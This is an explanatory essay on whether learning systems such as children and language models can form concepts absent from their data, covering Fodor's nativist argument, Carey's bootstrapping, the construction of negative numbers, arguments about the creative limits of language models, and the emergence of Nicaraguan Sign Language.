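# Can learning systems invent conceptual frameworks absent from their training data?

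## What does it mean for a concept to be absent from a learner's training data?

A learning system is anything that changes what it does in response to data, such as a child learning a language or a program fitting a curve to measurements. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether such a system can acquire concepts that its data did not contain, or whether, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, learning only rearranges what the learner had at the start. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, have made the question practical. Companies train these models on much of the text on the web, and people disagree about whether the models can get beyond the ideas in that text. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "new" and "absent" each have several meanings. Every learner also has more to work with than its data.

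### Concepts, frameworks and facts

Here, a concept is a mental or computational unit that groups cases together and that a learner can reuse in thinking, predicting or communicating. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as recombinable elements of thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly can use the same concept of a bird to think that birds have feathers. Grouping alone is not enough. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds "r" and "l", for example, but they don't need to be able to think about the "r" sound to hear that boundary. A concept also differs from the information a person stores with it. Someone who learns that penguins cannot fly gains a belief about birds without changing their concept of a bird.

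A conceptual framework is a set of interdependent concepts that determines which questions and explanations make sense. The standard example is Newtonian mechanics, whose reception the historian of science Thomas Kuhn emphasized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to explain why bodies attract one another, and many people at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they stopped treating the question as legitimate. After such a change, people may keep using a word but refer to different things with it. For example, "planet" included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's.

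New facts are much easier to produce than new concepts. In an essay on whether AI can create new knowledge, Andy Masley describes asking Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington. The answer, about half a billion, was new knowledge because it was sourced, appears to be true, and presumably nobody had believed it before. Two web searches would have been enough to work it out. Masley suspects that people who deny that AI can create new knowledge are really thinking of new concepts, and there he is closer to agreeing with them. He finds it hard to imagine a present-day deep learning model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had implied that they exist. Bill Benzon, on the blog New Savanna, considered whether an AI could have arrived at general relativity, and made the same distinction between saying something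 new in an existing conceptual language and adding an element to that language.

### Four senses of "absent"

A reader of Masley's essay proposed that an AI company filter every mention of negative numbers out of its training text, train a new model from scratch on the remainder, and see whether the model could come up with the idea. The company would first have to decide what counts as a mention, and it might mean at least four different things by calling the concept absent.

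A concept's absence might mean that the training data has no word for it. Text with "negative number" and "minus three" removed would still mention overdrafts, basements and nights at five below zero. People can have concepts that they have no word for. The *Arthashastra*, an Indian manual of statecraft from the 4th century BCE, describes ledgers for income, expenditure and balances. It contains no explicit negative numbers, but according to the mathematician David Mumford, in *What's so Baffling About Negative Numbers?*, its author Kautilya clearly understood that a person can be worth less than nothing. A learner who reads such a book and coins a term has mostly named a concept that was already there.

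A stricter filter would remove the idea wherever anyone states it or relies on it, and leave only ordinary counting and addition. The learner would then have to construct the concept, but it could do so in a line or two because the remaining terms are enough for a short definition.

Some concepts have no short definition in the available terms. Shortness is usually measured by description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to state a theory together with the data it explains. A program that describes curves as sums of powers of *x* can match a stretch of a sine wave as closely as anyone likes, but it needs more terms for every further oscillation, and its formula becomes inaccurate soon after the data end. A program with the sine function among its primitives, the basic operations it starts with, needs one short expression. The length of a definition therefore depends on the learner's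 vocabulary, which the learner can improve as it goes. A learner that names what it finds at each step may need only three short steps to define a concept that would fill a page if spelled out from scratch.

Finally, the learner may be unable to represent the concept at all. If a program can only draw straight lines, no amount of data will make it draw a wave, because waves lie outside its hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses it can represent. People may have such limits too. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), allows that there may be concepts human beings can never acquire because of their intellectual limitations. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Geraint Wiggins (2006) separated the rules that define a space of concepts from the rules a particular creator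 uses to search it, and noted that the search may be unable to reach some concepts in the space. An observer who sees only that a learner never produces a concept therefore cannot tell whether the learner is unable to represent it or unable to reach it by searching.

The experiment with the filtered text would test the second sense at most, since negative numbers do have a short definition.

### Minus three, from addition alone

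Suppose that a learner has the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with addition, and nothing else. It has no answer to "what is 2 take away 5?". The construction in the Open Logic Project's *From N to Z* supplies one. Take pairs of counting numbers, and treat (*a*, *b*) as equal to (*c*, *d*) whenever

*a* + *d* = *b* + *c*.

Then (2, 5) equals (0, 3), because 2 + 3 = 5 + 0, and (1, 4) and (10, 13) equal it too. All the pairs whose second number is three more than the first form one class, and that class is the new object, −3. The pair (*a*, *b*) stands for *a* − *b*, but the rule never uses subtraction. In *Constructing Z from N*, David Groisser (1993) warns students not to assume the properties that the construction has to establish.

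For the rule to work as a kind of equality, pairs linked by a chain of equalities must also equal each other. If (*a*, *b*) equals (*c*, *d*) and (*c*, *d*) equals (*m*, *n*), then *a* + *d* = *b* + *c* and *c* + *n* = *d* + *m*. Adding the two equations and cancelling *c* and *d* from both sides gives *a* + *n* = *b* + *m*, so the first pair equals the last. Adding two pairs means adding their first numbers and adding their second numbers, so minus three plus five is (0, 3) + (5, 0) = (5, 3), which equals (2, 0). The old numbers correspond to the pairs (*n*, 0), and their sums are unchanged. Multiplication, which for counting numbers is repeated addition, takes (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) to (*ac* + *bd*, *ad* + *bc*). Multiplying (0, 1) by itself gives (1, 0), so minus one times minus one is one.

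The learner started without minus three but with everything needed to construct it, except a reason to choose this definition. A slightly different rule could make (*a*, *b*) equal to (*c*, *d*) when *a* + *b* = *c* + *d*. That rule is just as short and consistent, but each class now corresponds to a sum, so the construction only reproduces the counting numbers. There are endlessly many definitions like this, and nearly all of them are useless.

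People had been calculating with negative numbers for more than 1,800 years before the construction from pairs appeared. Sketches of it survive in the unpublished papers of the 19th-century mathematician Richard Dedekind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dedekind's Contributions to the Foundations of Mathematics*. Mumford traces negative numbers to the Chinese *Nine Chapters*, a compendium from no later than the early 1st century CE, whose method for solving several equations at once constantly produces negative quantities. Its users laid out red rods for gains and black rods for losses. In India, Brahmagupta gave full rules for "fortunes" and "debts" in 628. Europeans took much longer to accept negative numbers. In about 300 CE, Diophantus of Alexandria met the equivalent of 4 = 4*x* + 20 and called the result absurd, according to the mathematics education site NRICH.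 Fermat drew his curves only where both coordinates were positive, and in 1843 Augustus De Morgan still complained that negative numbers lacked a rational explanation. Mumford attributes the delay to Euclid, whose geometry had no place for negative numbers, and to the problem that anyone who accepts −1 soon has to deal with its square root.

So a concept can be one short step from common knowledge and still go unused for centuries. The Chinese and Indian authors had equations to solve and accounts to keep, which also seems to have mattered. One commenter on Masley's essay pointed out that humans developed negative numbers bit by bit, and asked how anyone without a full account of human creativity could be certain where AI creativity might go.

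### Grades of novelty

New concepts differ in how much they add, and we can sort them into three grades. Recombination, the lowest, puts existing concepts together in a way that nobody had before, as in the price of a station in toast. A new abstraction, such as minus three, is a reusable concept that can be defined from old ones but that nobody had singled out. Framework change, the highest grade, replaces basic concepts, so that some old questions stop making sense and new ones arise, as with Newtonian mechanics.

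Most writers on AI and creativity instead use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's scheme, which she describes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space. Boden's example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and opened up aromatic chemistry.

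The two schemes overlap but don't match, because Boden sorts creative acts by how they come about, while the grades sort results by their relation to existing concepts. Exploration therefore has no grade of its own. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, as an example of exploration. A surprising move is a new item within the rules of Go, but there may or may not be a reusable concept behind it. Combination can yield more than recombination. Someone who compares the heart with a pump may form a general idea of pumping that covers both, which would be a new abstraction.

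The largest mismatch is between Boden's transformations and changes of framework. Boden concedes that any rule change, however trivial, makes new structures possible, so someone has to judge in each case whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Negative numbers count as a transformation because they drop the rule against taking a larger number from a smaller one. But they leave the counting numbers unchanged, so minus three is only a new abstraction. For a European brought up on Euclid, to whom a number was a count or a length, accepting minus three was arguably closer to a change of framework.

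Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, try to replace that judgement with a count. They represent a science as a graph in which every rule points to the assumptions it needs, and they score a change to any item by the number of rules that depend on it. The top score always belongs to an axiom, an assumption that needs no other, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on the assumptions beneath it. In one of their cases, the formula for momentum, *p* = *mv*, rests on absolute space and time, and it becomes *p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) when Einstein's assumptions replace them. The measure depends on the graph being accurate, and they expect it to suit formal fields such as mathematics best.

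In a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the AI researcher Alan Bundy questioned whether transformation is distinct from exploration. Rugby players explore the tactics that the rules allow. The sport's governing board changes the rules, but it could equally be said to explore a space of possible rules. On this view, transformation is exploration at a higher level, and when a computer does it, a human programmer has usually done the hard part by building that level. Boden had replied to an earlier version of the objection that transformation, unlike exploration, changes some of the initial rules. This distinction works only if everyone agrees on what the initial rules are. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) concludes that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by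 fixing a starting point.

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody had it before. Absence from a learner's training data concerns psychological creativity. A student who worked out the negative numbers from addition, without hints, would have invented a concept absent from their training data, even though other people already knew it.

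### What a learner has besides data

Specifying a learner's starting point means listing everything it had, not only its data. Every learner also has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Part of a child's bias is innate. For example, newborns already track patterns that look like faces. A program's bias comes from its architecture (the layout of its parts) and its training method.

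Much of what a system seems to invent can come from the primitives it was given. JAPE, a 1990s program that made punning riddles ("What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive"), impressed Boden, but its programmer had supplied templates for nine types of joke and a network of over 30,000 items with their sounds and spellings. Rewards can contribute as much. Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center describes art programs that altered their own rules at random and produced startling pictures. A person chose the best of each generation to breed the next, so much of the taste in the results was that person's.

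Some learners can act in an environment, where they can try an idea and see it fail. Some have other learners to talk to, and Benzon argues on New Savanna that new concepts do not get far without independent observers who can check them against a shared world. A person who poses a well-formulated question may also supply part of the new concept. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) report in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that the most creative outputs of language models so far owe a lot to careful prompting, and they cite Einstein and Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* argues that current models recombine ideas and explore solutions, but that their main weakness is in revising the formulation of the problem.

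None of this disqualifies a learner from having invented a concept, since Brahmagupta could draw on merchants' debts when he wrote rules for negative numbers. But it does affect how much of the new concept we should credit to the learner.

### How a language model learns

A language model learns in two stages. In the first, a training program feeds it a vast body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the model would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Nobody supplies definitions or grammar, but the numbers come to encode whatever regularities help with prediction.

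The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, and the training program makes an answer more likely if it scores well, either because people prefer it or because a check finds it correct. When someone uses the model, it continues their prompt token by token. An AI agent is the same model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and the result of each action goes back into the prompt.

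Franceschelli and Musolesi infer that such agents cannot yet reach transformational creativity because they are probabilistic models of human language, though they also call testing for it an open and potentially unsolvable problem. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what the training data contain. A check that passes one proof and fails another gives the model information that was in no text, and the model also learns from answers that it finds by luck and is rewarded for, so a concept could be missing from every document and still enter the model during training.

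It is also hard to know what text the largest models were trained on. *Creative Priming* (2026) observes that the more a model has taken in, the less difference there is between an idea it has never met and an idea nobody has had. To observe a model forming an absent concept, researchers can wait for a concept that no human has had, or they can train a model on text that lacks a concept humans already have. In the second case, they have to specify in which of the four senses the text lacks it.

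## Is there a reason in principle why a learner could not form a new concept?

Jerry Fodor argued for decades that learning never gives anyone a fundamentally new concept. By his reasoning, even the concept of a carburetor is innate. His argument applies equally to machines, so if it is sound, no learning system can invent a conceptual framework. Two other arguments, which concern only language models, are that these models can only reproduce the patterns in their training text and that they lack a kind of inference scientists need to arrive at new theories.

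### Fodor's argument

In classic experiments, a psychologist shows people shapes of different sizes and colours, calls some of them "daxes", and lets them work out that a dax is anything small or red. They presumably try out guesses, such as that daxes are the round ones, and keep the guess that fits. Fodor thought that all concept learning had to work like this. A blow to the head might also give someone a new concept, but he didn't count that as learning, because a blow is not evidence for anything. To test the guess that daxes are small or red, a participant must already be able to think of things as small or red. Fodor concluded that the experiment changes what people believe about daxes but gives them no new concept.

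Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish three versions of the argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The 1981 version has perhaps had the most influence on cognitive science, and it rests on three premises:

1. All learning consists of testing hypotheses.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has, or in logical combinations of them.
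3. Most concepts that we express in a single word are not combinations of other concepts.

It follows that nobody learns the concepts behind most words. Fodor's evidence for the third premise was that attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms had nearly always failed. He seemed uneasy about the conclusion, telling his readers "I am not convinced myself". In 2008 he dropped the third premise and argued that people cannot learn even concepts that combine simpler ones, because someone who tests whether a word means "green or triangular" is already using the concept of being green or triangular. He allowed that experience might still produce concepts through some brute process in the brain, but he did not call that learning.

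The argument also applies to neural networks. A network's design determines which values its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) can take, and training only selects among them. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, defends this core of the argument as undeniable, since there can be no induction without a hypothesis space. This core is right, as the program that can only draw straight lines illustrates. Few philosophers have accepted Fodor's conclusion, but Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, conceded that it had been hard to say exactly what is wrong with the argument.

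The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first two premises. Her paper *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) gives the example of the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn, finds the point it turns around, and stores the pattern of stars there as the sign for north. If it grows up in a planetarium whose sky turns around a different point, it later steers by that point instead. The bird never chooses between rival hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi object that the bird may just be filling in a value that an innate concept of north had left open.

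Carey's other example is closer to human thought. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms a concept of that kind of animal without trying out definitions. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with her that people can learn concepts without building them out of older ones. This seems a good reply to Fodor, but it has little bearing on invention, because the learner already expected animals to come in kinds and the data contained a kangaroo.

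### How children learn to count

Counting is a harder case, because nobody can point at the number seven as they can at a kangaroo. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) describes two ways that infants deal with quantity. They can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, with a mental symbol for each object but none for their number. They can also estimate the size of larger sets, but too roughly to tell 10 from 11. Toddlers also learn some grammar, such as the difference between "a" and "some", but none of these systems can represent exactly seven.

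Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They first learn what "one" means and treat all the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". Then they notice that when they count three things, they finish on the word they already use for sets of three. They match the order of the words to the order of sets that grow by one, and infer that each word means one more than the word before it. They reach this point a year and a half to two years after they first recite the list.

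Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner starts with placeholder symbols, knowing how they relate to one another but mostly not what they mean, and then fills in the meanings by analogy with something they understand better. As evidence that the change is deep, Carey points out that a child who knows only "one" and "two" on one task knows only those two on all the others. Studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no counting words, have also found no sign of number concepts beyond the early systems.

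Adults give children the list of counting words, so the children are reconstructing a concept that their culture already has. Carey acknowledges this and contrasts the children with scientists, who have to make up their own placeholders. Johannes Kepler, for example, coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever in the sun moved the planets, and spent years working out what it might be by comparing it with light and magnetism.

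She also thinks that bootstrapping can replace one framework with another. Many children have a single concept that mixes weight with density. They are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, and they cannot say which things will float. In one school curriculum, children who have said that a grain of rice weighs nothing see that 50 grains weigh something. They then work with diagrams of dots in boxes, where the number of dots represents weight and the number of dots per box represents density. At the start, "density equals weight divided by volume" is only a placeholder, because the child has no separate concept of weight or density to put into it.

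In *Innate and Learned*, the philosopher Georges Rey (2014) objects that bootstrapping presupposes what it is meant to explain. He argues that the few examples a child has seen fit infinitely many rules. For instance, each number word might mean one more than the last up to "twelve", and two more after that. A child who settles on "one more every time" must already be able to represent that rule. Rey accepts that children become able to use concepts they couldn't use before, but he thinks the range of concepts they could in principle express stays the same.

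Carey answers that on this view, it is true but empty to say that people are born with every concept they will ever use, since nobody denies that children have the potential to develop those concepts. She concedes that if infants turn out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers, then learning to count adds nothing to what they could in principle express, although her account of how they actually learn might still be right.

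A computer model by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) shows what such a definition might look like. As Carey describes it, the program started with the order of the counting words, concepts for sets of one to four things, some operations on sets, and a general notation for functions. It was then given sets of up to ten things, each paired with the right word, and "one" appeared far more often than the other words, as it does in parents' speech. The program was biased toward short rules. After evaluating more than 11,000 hypotheses, it found this one: if the set has one member, output "one"; otherwise remove a member, apply the same rule to the rest, and output the next word on the list. For a set of three, the program removes two things, gets "one" for the last, and moves forward two words to "three".

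Carey doubts that young children have such a powerful notation. But the model is useful here because it satisfies Fodor's first two premises, yet ends up with something it could not use before. The counting rule was in its hypothesis space from the start, as Fodor says it must be, but the program could not label a set of seven until the search found that rule.

### What a learner can express and what it can reach

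A system with very few primitives makes the difference clearer. Combinatory logic, which dates from the 1920s, has only two, S and K, and one rule for each:

K *x* *y* = *x*

S *x* *y* *z* = *x* *z* (*y* *z*)

K takes two things and returns the first. S takes three, applies the first and the second separately to the third, and then applies the first result to the second. For example, S K K *x* becomes K *x* (K *x*), which becomes *x*, so S K K returns whatever it receives. Any computation that a computer can carry out can be written using only S, K and brackets.

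S and K can express numbers. We can treat the number *n* as the instruction to do something *n* times. Adding one is then S (S (K S) K). Given a number *n*, an action *f* and a starting point *x*, the rules turn this expression into *f* (*n* *f* *x*), which means doing *f* to the starting point *n* times and then once more.

So an idea that takes children well over a year to grasp needs only five symbols. A learner could find it by trying all 448 expressions of that length. But there are about 1.9 quadrillion expressions with twenty symbols, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 34 million years to get through those with thirty. Most useful concepts are presumably much longer than that when written in S and K. The learner also needs a way to recognise a useful expression, since S (S (K S) K) looks no more promising than the other 447.

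Rule and Piantadosi think that human minds are universal in the same sense as S and K, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If so, learning cannot extend what a person can in principle express, because they can already express every concept. But learning is still not trivial, since a person may never think of most of those concepts. Their reply assumes that a concept is a kind of computation, whereas Fodor thought that a concept is about dogs because of its causal connection with actual dogs, which no string of symbols contains.

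Real learners also have limited memory, and naming things helps them work within it. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot directly form a concept that needs six. But if it first builds two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can form the six-symbol concept by combining the two names. Some computer programs now build libraries of named parts in this way. In an earlier paper with Joshua Tenenbaum, Rule and Piantadosi compared the child to a hacker, a programmer who keeps rewriting code to make it shorter, faster or easier to reuse.

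They also propose to measure possession of a concept in bits. They illustrate this with three word processors, each of which can produce the text of *The Hobbit*. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply all of the book's roughly 587,000 bits. With an unlabeled button for each of the nineteen chapters, the typist only has to supply their order, about 57 bits. With a single button for the whole book, the typist supplies almost nothing. All three programs can express the same texts, but the first barely possesses *The Hobbit* and the third possesses nearly all of it. In general, if a concept contains *T* bits and the learner has to get *R* of them from outside, the learner's degree of possession is *T* − *R*.

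This number can be negative. Someone who is used to thinking of space and time as Newton did may need more information to learn relativity than relativity contains, because they also have to overcome their existing concepts. This plausibly explains why changes of framework are difficult. The weakness of the measure is that any experience that makes a concept slightly easier to reach counts as concept learning, so the measure doesn't tell us when a learner has invented something.

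Random search offers another way out of Fodor's circle. Deigan (2023) points out in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* that someone can do a thing by luck without having the ability to do it. For example, a person who opens a safe by dialling random numbers was not able to open it beforehand. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may hit on one it could not have produced at will, find that it fits, and keep it. The learner can then use the concept whenever needed.

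Fodor's argument establishes only that no learner can get outside its hypothesis space. This is a serious limit for a program that can only draw straight lines, but it hardly constrains a language model that can write and run programs. Most programming languages are universal in the same sense as S and K, up to the limits of the machine's memory.

### Does a language model only reproduce its training data?

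People who say that language models only reproduce their training data sometimes mean that the models copy. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *Language and Thought* (2024) that they cannot usually be doing this. A model can copy an answer only if the prompt and the answer occur together in its training text, and there isn't enough text in the world to cover what people ask. But a model could write original sentences without using any new concepts.

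A language model can produce text that is improbable given its training data. This contradicts a stronger version of the claim, which holds that a model can only produce probable text and that new concepts are by definition improbable. To choose its next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, raises the number *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results. No power of *e* is zero, so every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is never zero either. In practice, software may round very small values down to zero or discard unlikely tokens on purpose. A model trained only on text from before 1915 would give some probability even to Einstein's paper on general relativity.

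Having some chance of producing the general relativity paper doesn't show that the model could invent the theory, because a monkey at a typewriter has some chance too. The size of the probability matters, and so does whether anything would recognise the paper if it appeared. If an idea has a probability of one in a million, someone has to draw about a million samples and pick out the right one, which supplies about 20 bits of information. If the idea needs 100 bits, they would have to draw about 10³⁰ samples, which is too many to search. As with the typist and *The Hobbit*, the missing bits have to come from somewhere, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a person who writes a helpful prompt. Training on human text can make an idea more likely, but it can also make it less likely if nearly all of the text assumes the opposite.

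Reinforcement learning can make an unlikely idea more likely. Suppose an idea requires two steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The model will take both in about one attempt in a million. If a check rewards the first step on its own, training might raise that step's probability to one half, and then about one attempt in 2,000 will contain both. The model can then build on the first step, much as the five-symbol mind built on a group of symbols by naming it. After enough rounds, the model may routinely write things that its original training text made extremely unlikely. But the method doesn't help if only the complete idea earns a reward and the model never produces it. To have a concept, the model must also be able to use the idea again after writing it once, either because the text is still in its prompt or because training has changed its weights.

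In 2023, the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik made the related claim that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which passes on what people already know. Their evidence included a test with everyday objects, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models which objects go together, and then how to do a job without the usual tool. For drawing a circle without a compass, for example, the options were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove.

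| | Which objects go together? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Five language models | 59% to 83% | 8% to 75% |

Random guessing among three objects would give about 33%, so the worst model must have favored a wrong answer, perhaps the ruler, because people mention rulers and compasses together. That fits the idea that models follow associations in text. But the best model chose correctly three times out of four, and if the limit applied to language models in principle, the five tested should not differ so much. The original article's title says that models cannot do these things "(yet)". The test also concerns the lowest grade of novelty, since drawing a circle with a teapot combines two familiar concepts and requires no new one.

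In a related experiment, children played with an unfamiliar machine and figured out how it worked. The models struggled to draw the same conclusions from written descriptions of the evidence the children had produced. This task is closer to forming a new concept, though the models had no chance to try the machine.

It is hard to tell from models' output whether they can form new concepts. Mossel (2026) complains that outsiders cannot verify whether an AI system's finding is new while its training data are closed and unsearchable. Anyone who claims that a finding was already in the training data faces the same difficulty.

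### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for a different limit in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026). He claimed that language models can do deduction and induction but not abduction, the third kind of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and that new scientific theories depend on abduction. Peirce illustrated the three kinds with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and a handful comes from the bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If we take out handful after handful and they are all white, induction suggests that every bean in the bag is white. If we find some white beans on a table next to the bag, abduction suggests that they came from it.

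Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both the guess about the beans on the table, which uses a rule we already know, and Einstein's much harder task of coming up with a new rule. He also writes that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, requires an abductive leap. Language models now solve most of those puzzles, so by this standard they can perform abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a narrower claim, in which Zahavy grants that models can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does, and denies only that they can invent a cause that nobody has described in words.

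Zahavy's case study is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He then imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist drops objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as they would on earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which is known as the equivalence principle. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found the right measure of curved spacetime, but they rejected it because they wrongly believed it did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein completed his equations in November 1915. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have done the mathematics, and even corrected the mistake, but someone would have had to supply the equivalence principle.

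Zahavy uses this history against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 2008 that discovery is a form of data compression. In his account, a curious learner looks for regularities that let it describe its observations more briefly, and is rewarded for its progress. Zahavy replies that such a learner had almost nothing to gain in 1907. Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well, and experiments had confirmed that gravitational and inertial mass are equal to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had no reason to rethink space and time, and might have added the planet instead.

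This is a good argument against a learner that uses only prediction errors, but it is weaker against one that compresses its data. A description length includes the theory as well as the data. Physicists in 1907 had one theory in which gravity acts instantly at a distance and another in which nothing travels faster than light, so a single framework that replaced both could have shortened the total description. Zahavy himself says that this conflict motivated Einstein and that an AI system could plausibly detect it. He also mentions that Einstein's 1913 theory failed to account for Mercury's orbit and that this counted against it, so the data did help to select the final equations.

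Zahavy anticipates the point about simplicity and answers that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, since Einstein worked through years of more complicated equations to reach it. This is a difficulty for any learner that requires improvement at every step. But Schmidhuber's critics need to show that no search for shorter descriptions could get past those more complicated equations, and Zahavy doesn't show this. He adds that models which struggle to work out the rules of basic arithmetic could hardly invent new physics, but that premise is now badly out of date.

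As a remedy, Zahavy proposes connecting language models to world models, which are programs that simulate a physical environment in which an agent can act. He thinks that Einstein reached the principle of equivalence by imagining bodily sensations, and that an AI system would likewise need to be able to cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. The main evidence is Einstein's testimony that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. This is evidence of how one person reached the idea, and it doesn't rule out other routes. According to Carey, for instance, James Clerk Maxwell worked out his theory of electromagnetism using diagrams and equations borrowed from the mechanics of fluids.

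It is also unclear what the simulation would add. Newton's mechanics implies that objects in an accelerating box appear to fall together, and that objects on earth do too if inertial and gravitational mass are equal. A model could deduce both from a textbook. Einstein added the assumption that no experiment in the box, even one with light, could distinguish acceleration from gravity. From this he inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks. Nobody has felt either effect, so a simulator that had learned its physics from everyday scenes would presumably leave them out, and one that included them would have got them from general relativity.

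Zahavy restricts his proposal to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he suggests, formal systems might take the place of the physical world, and a language model can already experiment with them by writing a proof and running it through a checker.

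## What did deaf children in Nicaragua create, and what were they given?

To see how much real learners add to what they receive, we need to know what they received. Ordinary language learning is a poor test because the people around a child already have the language. In Nicaragua, several hundred deaf children came together in the late 1970s and 1980s without a language they could perceive, and they made a new one. Linguists began to study it while many of its creators were still young.

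### How the language arose

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans rarely met one another. Most families kept deaf relatives at home, and the few schools and clinics took only small numbers of children. A deaf child in this position often develops homesign, a system of gestures for talking with the family. According to Senghas, Kita and Özyürek's *Children creating core properties of language* (2004), these systems varied widely from one Nicaraguan to another, and no common sign language developed from them.

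In 1977 an expanded elementary school for special education opened in Managua, the capital. A vocational school followed in 1981, by which time the number of deaf pupils had grown from about 50 to more than 200. Their teachers used Spanish and concentrated on lip-reading, with little success. But the pupils gestured to one another in the schoolyard and on the bus, and by the mid-1980s deaf teenagers were also meeting at weekends. Their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language, which younger children learned as they arrived. The staff took the signing for mime, and in 1986 the education ministry asked the American linguist Judy Kegl for help. She and other researchers noticed that the youngest children used more complex signing than the older ones who had started the language. When the language was 40 years old, it was the main language of about 1,500 people, according to the Language Acquisition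 and Development Research Laboratory at Barnard College in New York.

Researchers divide signers into cohorts, groups who entered the community in the same period. Senghas (2003) explains that when children give a sign a new use, other children pick it up, including younger ones who arrive later, but adults do not. Each cohort therefore grows up with a richer language than the one before. If adults still sign much as they did in adolescence, researchers can see several stages of the language's history by filming all the cohorts in a single year. That assumption is plausible but hard to check without early recordings.

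### Rolling down a hill

Senghas, Kita and Özyürek filmed ten signers from each of three cohorts, all of whom had started signing by the age of six, and ten hearing Spanish speakers. Everyone watched a cartoon and told its story to a peer. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. The manner of motion (wobbling or rolling) and the path (downward) occur together, but someone describing the scene with their hands can show both in one movement or make a separate movement for each.

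| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

The figures are shares of the expressions that included both manner and path, and some expressions used both methods. No hearing person split the two, so the children didn't get the split from the gestures around them. Splitting them can create ambiguity, since "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that the cat rolled first and then descended. The signers repeated the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll", to show that both happened at once. They could also put the whole string between two uses of another sign, as in "waddle roll descend roll waddle". Signers in all three cohorts used this pattern, and it never appeared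 in the Spanish speakers' gestures.

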